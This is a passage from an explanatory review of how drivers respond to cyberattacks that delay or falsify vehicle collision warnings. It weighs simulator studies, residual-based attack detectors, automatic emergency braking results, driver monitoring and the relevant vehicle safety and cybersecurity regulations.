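In *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same 32 people's speeds and reactions. Trained drivers were more likely to slow down after an attack began, even before any message appeared, and their first reaction came about nine seconds sooner. A first reaction could be as small as glancing at a mirror or putting a second hand on the wheel, but during the lane changes only pulling over counted. Because the nine-second difference combines such different actions, it is not comparable with a braking time.

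In the same analysis, drivers who admitted to more deliberate traffic violations slowed down less, while those who scored higher on disinhibition, a measure of willingness to ignore social restraints, slowed down more. Both results need to be replicated because the analysis compared many traits among few participants.

The training also closely resembled the test. One of its questions asked what the driver would do if the car changed lanes by itself, which later happened in the experiment. All participants experienced the attacks in the same order. Every drive after the training included an attack, so the experiment could not show whether trained drivers would also pull over for an ordinary electrical fault. If they did, training millions of drivers could cause many unnecessary stops for every attack it helped with.

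Any kind of lesson may make people more alert, which is a weakness of such training studies. A newer experiment at Old Dominion University addressed this by using a placebo program. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, trained one group of drivers for attacks on automated cars and gave another group the placebo. In the simulator, the trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. This suggests that the content of the training improved both attention and driving.

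The evidence that general knowledge about computer security helps drivers is weaker. In Aliebrahimi's study, people who were familiar with terms such as "spoofing" tended to score higher on questions about what was happening around them. Aliebrahimi made 28 such comparisons with only 20 participants, and seven were clearly significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Some of them concerned attitudes rather than knowledge, such as how protected people felt against identity theft. None showed that knowledgeable drivers were more likely to stop.

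### How quickly people respond to an alert about an attack

Ban and Jeon tested how people respond when the car announces an attack. They put 45 people in a simulated Level 4 car, which needs no supervision in most conditions. One group had nothing else to do, another typed on a laptop, and the third typed while playing a spoken word game. Each person received six messages about attacks, one per drive, with a two-second beep, and was asked to press a pedal in response.

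People with no other task took an average of 3.8 seconds to press the pedal. Those who were typing took about 4.6 seconds, and the word game made almost no further difference. The tasks had a much larger effect on awareness of the road. On questions about the surrounding traffic, the idle group scored 84% and the other two groups about 30%, so the typists were far less ready to decide what to do next.

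Even the idle group took more than three times as long as the 1.2 seconds in the alert rule. Each message had about 25 words, which take several seconds to read. A red light or a tone is quicker to understand because it has only one meaning. An alert explaining that the collision warning might be under attack would take longer to understand, and in an emergency the driver would probably hit the lead car before finishing reading it.

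### Where the results disagree

The experiments differ on whether the seriousness of an attack matters. Aliebrahimi's participants stopped for traffic lights but not for a dark instrument panel, and the Massachusetts drivers slowed down when the car changed lanes but not for the dashboard signs. Ban and Jeon found no significant difference in response time between attacks on private data and attacks related to safety, probably because their participants had to press a pedal for every message while the car drove normally throughout. In the other two experiments, participants had to decide whether the problem was serious enough to act on.

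Studies also differ on whether drivers stop for instrument failures. None of Aliebrahimi's 20 participants stopped for one, and hardly any of the uninformed ordinary drivers in the truck did, but half of the people in the 2019 experiment pulled over for an engine light. An engine light has a familiar meaning, unlike a flickering panel, which could explain the difference, but with ten participants it could also be chance.

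Knowing in advance that an attack was possible roughly halved the truck drivers' reaction time, while the messages the Massachusetts drivers received during the attack did not significantly change how often they pulled over. The truck drivers who were warned had time to think about what they would do, but the Massachusetts drivers had to interpret the message while something strange was already happening.

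The evidence on trust is also mixed. Payre and colleagues conclude that the failures reduced trust, but their participants' average questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between drives with and without failures. People who took over reported less trust than those who didn't, which could mean that distrustful people are quicker to take over. Ban and Jeon cite a 2024 study by Lim and colleagues in which trust stayed low even after a later drive without an attack, whereas trust recovered quickly after the obvious steering failure described earlier. Drivers may forgive a fault more easily than a deliberate attack, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

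### Collision warnings falsified through the tracker

None of these experiments tested whether real people would brake when an attacker had manipulated the collision warning through the tracker. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but without one, the claim that this kind of attack would make drivers crash rests on simulated drivers and experiments with ordinary warnings.

In one of Ban and Jeon's scenarios, an attacker similarly makes the car read a false speed of 60 mph, so the car tells the driver to slow down. But the message was one of six that called for a pedal press, the car was driving itself, and there was no lead car to hit. Lees and Lee tested real people with false collision alarms, but the experimenters chose when the alarms sounded.

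The attacks in the human experiments were also much easier to notice than a late warning would be. Training can teach drivers what to do when they hear a siren or see a ransom demand or a dark instrument panel. But a driver whose warning comes half a second late sees a normal red light and has no reason to suspect an attack, so the benefits of training in these studies may not carry over to late warnings.

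Researchers could test this in a driving simulator, without attacking a car. They could show the warning light exactly as the attacked tracker would have produced it, and compare drivers who get the warning on time with drivers who get it late. The main difficulty is that each participant can be properly surprised only once, and so provides little data.

The invented spread of reaction times used earlier gives a rough estimate of how many people a study would need. In that example, a half-second delay raises the crash rate from 35% to 81%, and a study would need about 15 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A delay of 0.2 seconds raises the crash rate to about 52%, and the same chance of detection would require about 130 people in each group. The experiments described here had between eight and 17 people in each separate group, so studies of that size could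 detect the published attack but would probably miss a subtler one.

Those numbers assume participants who have not yet formed habits around the system.

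## Which defences work when the driver is part of the system

Training is unlikely to help drivers against a late warning, so most of the defence has to come from the car. Engineers can check the sensor readings before the tracker uses them, give the brakes a separate sensor, or change what the driver sees and when.

### Comparing each reading with its prediction

The Kalman filter already calculates what the simplest test needs. In every frame it finds the residual $r_t$, the difference between the readings and their predicted values. It also calculates the covariance $S_t$ that this difference should have if nothing is wrong:

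$$r_t = y_t - C\hat{x}_t, \qquad S_t = C\hat{\Sigma}_t C^\top + \Psi$$

The chi-squared test combines the two into one number and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold $\eta$:

$$z_t = r_t^\top S_t^{-1} r_t > \eta$$

If there is no attack and the noise is normally distributed, $z_t$ follows a chi-squared distribution. An engineer can then choose the threshold $\eta$ that gives a desired false alarm rate, as *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) explains. With two readings per frame, the chance of a false alarm in one frame is $e^{-\eta/2}$.

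In the earlier example with invented variances, the camera overestimates the distance by 12 meters while the radar and the prediction are correct. That gives a $z_t$ of 30, compared with an average of 2 when nothing is wrong. But the tracker runs 20 times a second, so even a 1% false alarm rate per frame means a false alarm every five seconds on average. The table shows the effect of making false alarms rarer, assuming an attacker who sees the true readings, as in the warning study, and can adjust for the noise in them.

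| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Largest steady camera error without an alarm | Resulting tracker error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9.2 | 6.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 minute | 14.2 | 8.4 m | 1.7 m |
| 1 hour | 22.4 | 10.6 m | 2.1 m |
| 100 hours | 31.6 | 12.6 m | 2.5 m |

The driver in the opening case had 1.8 meters to spare. To rule out a tracker error of that size, this test would have to give a false alarm about every three minutes.

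Without the radar, the test would be even weaker. The estimate would move toward the false camera readings, halving the residual in each frame, and after a few frames the test would detect nothing unusual. An attacker who introduced the error gradually would never produce a large residual.

### Adding up small errors

A cumulative test, usually called CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals:

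$$Q_t = \max(0,\; Q_{t-1} + |r_t| - b)$$

The test raises an alarm when the total $Q_t$ passes a threshold. The allowance $b$ is larger than the typical residual, so the total keeps falling back to zero under ordinary noise but climbs under a persistent error. According to *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020), earlier work found that this test limits attackers more tightly than a threshold on each residual. The test is harder to tune because no exact formula links its threshold to the false alarm rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) developed an approximate method and tried it on a simulated chemical reactor.

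Suppose the test uses the camera residual from the example, with an allowance of 4 meters and a threshold of 20. By a standard approximation, it would give a false alarm at most about once every hundred hours. It would detect the 12-meter error in the fourth frame. The largest steady error it would tolerate is 5 meters at the camera and one meter in the tracker. That tracker error is well below the 2.5 meters that the chi-squared test allows at a similar false alarm rate.

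But the attacker doesn't need a steady error. In the opening case, a warning four frames late is enough to cause a crash, so the tracker's error only has to grow from half a meter to two meters over four frames. The camera residuals would be 3, 5, 7 and 9 meters, and the total would reach 9, less than half the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 9 would cause false alarms every few minutes.

The randomness monitor checks whether residuals fall on both sides of zero, as they normally do. If an attacker always pushes the estimate the same way, the residuals tend to share the same sign. The monitor works well against a long attack but provides little evidence of one lasting a fifth of a second, because that attack produces only four residuals, and four in a row share the same sign by chance one time in eight.

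### Checking the camera against the radar

Comparing the two sensors directly avoids much of this difficulty. False camera readings gradually distort the tracker's prediction, but they don't affect the radar. In the example, the difference between the camera and radar distances normally varies by about 2.2 meters, or 1.1 meters when averaged over four frames. During the four-frame attack, the average difference would be 6.75 meters, about six times its normal variation. A threshold somewhat below that would almost never produce a false alarm.

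This is the most promising result for any of the tests, but it assumes that each camera error is independent of the last. Real camera errors can persist for seconds, for example when the road slopes or the lead car has an unusual shape, and averaging doesn't remove them. If the camera often misjudges distance by several meters, the threshold has to be higher and the short attack may go undetected. An engineer would need to measure these errors on real roads before choosing the threshold.

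Such a check might catch the published attack, which needed to change the camera's velocity reading by up to 18 meters per second while the radar's stayed correct. But the much smaller velocity error that would keep the light yellow might be hard to distinguish from noise, because small distance errors have a large effect on the camera's velocity reading.

Zhou and colleagues, who tested the five camera-radar networks, recommend cross-checks of this kind. They also recommend that a system estimate each sensor's current reliability, adjust the weights to match, and have a safe way to continue when one sensor becomes useless. They base these proposals on their measurements but have not yet built them.

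When one camera and one radar disagree, a cross-check also can't determine which is wrong. Methods that recover the true state despite false readings usually require at least half of the sensors to be sound, according to *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

The same paper studies cryptographic authentication, which lets a receiver verify that nobody altered a message on its way through the car. Authenticating every message uses computing power and network capacity, but in three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of the messages was enough to keep control satisfactory under attack. Authentication would stop someone who changes data between the camera and the tracker, but not someone who puts a printed pattern on the lead car, because the resulting message is authentic even though the distance in it is wrong.

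### What an attacker can do against any test

Some attacks are undetectable however clever the test. Bai, Gupta and Pasqualetti (2017), in *On Kalman Filtering with Compromised Sensors*, studied the link between how stealthy a sensor attack is and how much error it can cause. An earlier conference paper, Bai and Gupta's *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor*, works through a simple case with one changing quantity and one sensor, whose readings the attacker can replace completely:

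$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is random noise, and $a$ sets how much of the current value carries over to the next step. In one of the paper's attacks, applied to driving, the attacker would simulate a lead car that moves as unpredictably as the real one, add realistic sensor noise, and send the resulting readings to the tracker. These false readings have exactly the statistics that the filter's model predicts, so no test based on the readings can do better than guessing.

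If $a$ is between −1 and 1, the quantity tends to return to its average and the error stays limited. With $a = 0.9$ and both noise variances equal to 1, the attack raises the mean squared error from about 1.5 to 9.0. Bai and Gupta also derived an upper limit for attacks that disturb the statistics slightly:

$$\tilde{P} \leq \frac{(K^2 + 2aK\alpha)(1 + 2\epsilon)\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_w^2}{1 - a^2}$$

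Here, $\tilde{P}$ is the long-run mean squared error, $K$ is the filter's gain, $\sigma_z^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are the variances of the residual and the noise, and $\alpha$ depends on what the attacker knows. The number $\epsilon$ measures how far the false readings may depart from normal statistics. The attacker can do damage even when $\epsilon$ is zero, and can do more with every increase in $\epsilon$.

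For $a$ of 1 or more, the error has no upper limit. The tracker's distance estimate belongs in this category, because a car 40 meters away does not tend to return to some average distance. A stealthy attacker who controlled a warning system's only sensor could in time produce an error of any size. An uncompromised radar changes this, because its measurements would soon conflict with the false position of the car. The result therefore supports adding a second sensor much more strongly than it supports more elaborate tests of a single sensor.

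Detection also takes time, and an attack on a warning needs only a fraction of a second, so it leaves little evidence for any test to use. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, considered attacks on control signals, but their measure of stealth is useful here too. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if no test that reliably detects it can make its false alarm probability fall faster than about $e^{-\epsilon k}$ as the number of readings, $k$, grows. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and there are 20 readings a second, that probability could fall to about six in a million after a minute, but only to about 90% after half a second. The second figure is only an illustration, because the definition describes long runs.

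### Why a detector's alarm is one more alert

Newer detectors need fewer assumptions, although they still trade false alarms against missed attacks. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) describes a detector that compares each reading with a weighted average of recent ones. It doesn't need the exact distribution of the noise, and in experiments it performed about as well as an optimal cumulative test. Its guarantee on false alarms covers attackers who act intermittently, and its guarantee on missed attacks applies only above a certain attack strength. A planned attack that makes small changes in consecutive frames could fall outside both. The experiments used general control systems, so they don't give a false alarm rate for a car in traffic.

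The seven monitors in the lane-keeping study described earlier each had a false alarm rate of 1%. At 20 readings a second, even that rate would be intolerable if every alarm reached the driver.

Even a much better detector would give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it gives one false alarm per 100 hours, people drive 300 hours a year, and one driver in 10,000 is attacked each year (an invented figure, and probably far too high). There would then be 30,000 false alarms for every attack. Drivers would be right to assume that an alarm was false, and the habit of ignoring it could spread to the collision warning itself. In the experiment by Lees and Lee, drivers who had received random false alarms braked less when the danger was real.

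A true alarm may not help either, since even the idle participants in Ban and Jeon's experiment responded to messages about attacks too slowly for an emergency.

If a car can brake by itself, the detector can trigger the brakes directly. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) shows that a Kalman filter tolerates false readings of the car's own speed only up to a limit. In an earlier simulation, reporting a fixed speed of 90 km/h consistently caused a collision, while 60 km/h did not. In the paper's design, an alarm switches adaptive cruise control to emergency braking, which prevents the collision if the detector is accurate and fast enough. The driver doesn't have to judge the alarm, but every false alarm causes an emergency stop, possibly with another car close behind. An attacker could also set off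 the detector on purpose.

### Automatic braking with its own sensor

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can make up for a missed warning if it doesn't depend on the same false readings. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by running OpenPilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The car traveled at 50 mph toward a slower vehicle, usually doing 30 mph, from 60 or 230 meters away. The six traffic situations included a sudden stop and a car cutting in. They tested each combination of safety measures in 360 simulations, 120 for each of three types of attack, with ten repetitions of each setup.

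The team altered the output of OpenPilot's neural network directly, using error sizes that earlier studies had produced with printed patterns. The distance attack added 10 meters to the estimated gap when it was below 80 meters, 15 meters when it was below 25, and 38 meters when it was below 20. The steering attack changed the curve of the planned path by 3%. A third attack combined the two. With no safety measures, every simulation ended in an accident.

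The simulated driver follows fixed rules and takes 2.5 seconds to react. The driver brakes hard in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, a speed more than 10% over the limit, a gap shorter than about one car length, or a vehicle cutting in. If the car gets within half a meter of a lane line or gives a lane departure warning, the driver steers back. The range check imitates OpenPilot's own limits on acceleration and braking commands. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

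| Safety measures | False distance | False steering path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and range check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, range check and AEB using the false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, range check and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| AEB using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |

The first column is the most relevant to collision warnings. AEB prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it shared the false distance. The simulated driver prevented 40% of the accidents. The driver braked in about two thirds of these runs, so in roughly a quarter of the runs the driver braked and crashed anyway. In the remaining third, nothing triggered the driver's rules in time.

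The 100% is probably too optimistic for a real car. The simulated AEB starts braking when the time to collision falls below the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8. At 50 mph, that is 5.9 seconds, or a gap of about 53 meters if the lead car is doing 30 mph. Braking at 0.4g needs only about 10 meters at that closing speed. Production systems wait much longer, partly to avoid braking unnecessarily. In the earlier study of attacks on OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control, the car still crashed in 48.7% of runs when AEB had its own camera.

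OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, 10 of them when the lead vehicle stopped suddenly. Some of the accidents in the table might have happened anyway.

Adding a separate sensor means choosing whether AEB needs both sensors to agree before it brakes, a choice the simulation didn't involve. If AEB brakes only when the camera and the radar both detect an obstacle, an attacker can disable it by hiding the lead car from either one. If one sensor is enough, a false object in either can cause a needless emergency stop. The French drivers who complained of phantom braking would have reason to prefer the first design, but it is easier to defeat by attacking the camera.

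### Why extra protection did worse against combined attacks

The driver alone prevented 69% of the accidents in the combined attacks, but the driver, range check and AEB together prevented only 50 to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to AEB, which has the highest priority in their simulation and overrides the driver. AEB is poor at keeping a car in its lane, and its override stops drivers who would have steered back.

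The paper's table doesn't support this. With the driver and the range check but no AEB, the share had already dropped from 69% to 38%, so AEB can't have caused that drop. The drop is about five times what chance would normally produce with 120 runs in each group, if the runs are independent. Adding AEB then raised the share by 12 or 13 percentage points.

The range check is the most obvious possible cause of the additional accidents. In almost all of them, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. Such accidents rose from 22.5% of runs to 54%. The driver braked almost as often as before (59% of runs instead of 64%) and steered equally often, so the driver's responses seem to have become less effective. This could happen if the check also limited the driver's own emergency braking to 3.5 meters per second squared. But the paper gives the check the lowest priority, which should prevent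 that, and the check made little difference when the attacker used only one type of false data. The simulation or the table may also contain an error.

The study doesn't include a run with the driver and AEB but no range check. Without one, the result is weak evidence that AEB should give way to the driver. It is better evidence that safety measures can interfere with one another, so engineers need to test them together.

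The study's machine learning defence had a similar problem. It tracked the cumulative difference between OpenPilot's commands and those of a second model, which received true readings, and let the second model drive when the difference grew too large. Under the distance attack, this cut collisions with the lead vehicle from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But 66% of the runs then ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it, so the defence prevented only about a third of accidents.

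### Showing the driver what the car perceives

A display that marks the vehicles the car has detected could help a driver notice one it has missed. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a moving simulator with 48 drivers and a Level 2 system. One group saw colored boxes around detected objects, projected onto the view of the road. A second saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver then encountered six failures that triggered no alarm, in which the box around a hazard was missing or the planned path ran straight through the hazard.

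Drivers rated their own awareness 0.61 points higher with the boxes than with no display, against an average rating of 5.2. Adding the planned path to the boxes gave lower ratings than the boxes alone, perhaps because it cluttered the view. The path mainly increased trust in the car, which is a drawback when the car is wrong. Trust rose by 16 points with the path alone and by 21 with the path and boxes together, against an overall average of 46.

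It is less certain whether the displays helped drivers take over. Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events analyzed, and the type of display had no significant direct effect. Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect: the displays raised awareness, and greater awareness went with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian might well report greater awareness than one who had not, whatever the display showed.

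The participants also practiced one silent failure beforehand, and each condition had only 12 drivers. Lighting had a clearer effect than the displays. At night, drivers took over less successfully and about 0.6 seconds later. (The paper contradicts itself on whether their awareness rose or fell at night.)

A display that draws boxes around detected cars helps the driver notice some attacks on a collision warning but not others. If a printed pattern makes the detector miss the lead car, the missing box is a useful clue. If the attack makes the system place the lead car two meters too far away, the box still looks right, because nobody can see a two-meter error from a colored outline at highway speed. The display also doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

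### Watching the driver and warning earlier

Driver monitoring uses a camera inside the car to follow the driver's eyes or head, and alerts them when they look away for too long. The European Union has required a distraction warning on all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h (31 mph), it must respond once the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds. In the opening case, the cars would collide 2.7 seconds after the red light if nobody braked, so a driver who had only just looked down would hit the lead car before the distraction warning came. The alert is more useful against long or repeated glances, which it can interrupt before any danger develops.

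Carmakers could also use the monitoring camera to adjust the timing of the collision warning. If the driver is looking away, the alert rule could allow two seconds for the driver to react instead of 1.2. In the opening case, the light would turn red eight meters sooner. The published attack delays the light by half a second, or five meters, so the distracted driver would still stop in time. A driver watching the road would get the normal timing and no extra false alerts. This fits the track tests by Kiefer and colleagues, in which warnings helped only people who were looking down.

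If the car also monitors the driver, an attacker would have to delay the warning for longer or deceive a second camera that faces the driver. But monitoring also makes errors. In both fatal Ford crashes, the system was monitoring the driver and did not prevent the crash.

A disagreement between the camera and the radar could also change when the warning comes. Instead of averaging the two distances, the alert rule could use the shorter one. If the camera reads 52 meters and the radar 40, the rule would use 40, and the light would turn red on time without any message about an attack. When nothing is wrong, the sensor noise in the example would make the shorter reading about 0.9 meters too short on average. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the warning would come less than a tenth of a second early, which few drivers would notice.

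The drawback is that one false short reading is now enough to cause a false alert. That tradeoff seems reasonable in a car that only warns, because a driver who looks up at a false alert can see that the road is clear, but may not look up at all without an alert. The tradeoff would be worse if the same rule controlled the brakes.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a more general version of this idea on simulated adaptive cruise control. Their software estimates which situations could have produced a given camera reading and acts on the most dangerous one. Of 45 scenarios that were unsafe without the software, it made 33 (73%) safe, and trips in those 33 took only 2.8% longer on average. The errors came from conditions such as rain and fog, so the method has not yet been tested against an attacker who looks for the cases it handles badly.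 The simulations also had no driver, so they did not test whether the extra caution would annoy one.

### What the rules require

Regulators treat security, driver behavior and warning performance mostly as separate subjects.

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. A carmaker must have an approved process for managing security throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test that its protections work before the type can go on sale. It must also monitor for attacks and be able to analyze them afterward, which could help an investigator tell an attack from a driver's mistake. The regulation leaves the choice of tests largely to the carmaker and the approval authority, and it does not cover how drivers respond when an attack gets through.

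Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for automotive security engineering, to show that they meet the regulation. It sets out how to identify threats and rate each one by how feasible the attack is and how much harm it could do to safety, finances, operation and privacy. To rate an attack that delays a collision warning, an analyst has to assume something about what the driver will do. The standard doesn't require an experiment to check that assumption, so one analyst could rate the attack as minor because the driver is responsible for braking, while another could rate it as severe by assuming the driver is looking at a phone.

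ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor performs poorly in fog. It also covers foreseeable misuse, including drivers relying on a system too much, so it is the natural standard to use when studying how people respond to late and missing warnings. But it excludes deliberate attacks, which the security standard covers.

The rules on warnings and braking account for the driver in a limited way. In some tests under the US standard for AEB, a robot presses the brake one second after the collision warning, while Euro NCAP's robot waits 1.2 seconds. UN Regulation No. 152 sets timing rules and also requires the car to tell the driver when the system fails. All of these tests use true sensor readings. For cars, the United States has no binding counterpart to UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity, only voluntary guidance from NHTSA.

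None of these rules appears to require testing an attack and the driver's response together. The existing track tests could be adapted to do this crudely, without attacking a car. A laboratory could work out how long an attacker can delay the warning before the car's checks detect it, add that delay to the robot's reaction time, and see whether the car still stops. For the published attack, the robot would brake 1.7 seconds after the warning should have come, instead of 1.2. A robot can't reproduce the behaviour of a driver who has spent a year learning to trust the warning, so the harder part of the test would still need people.
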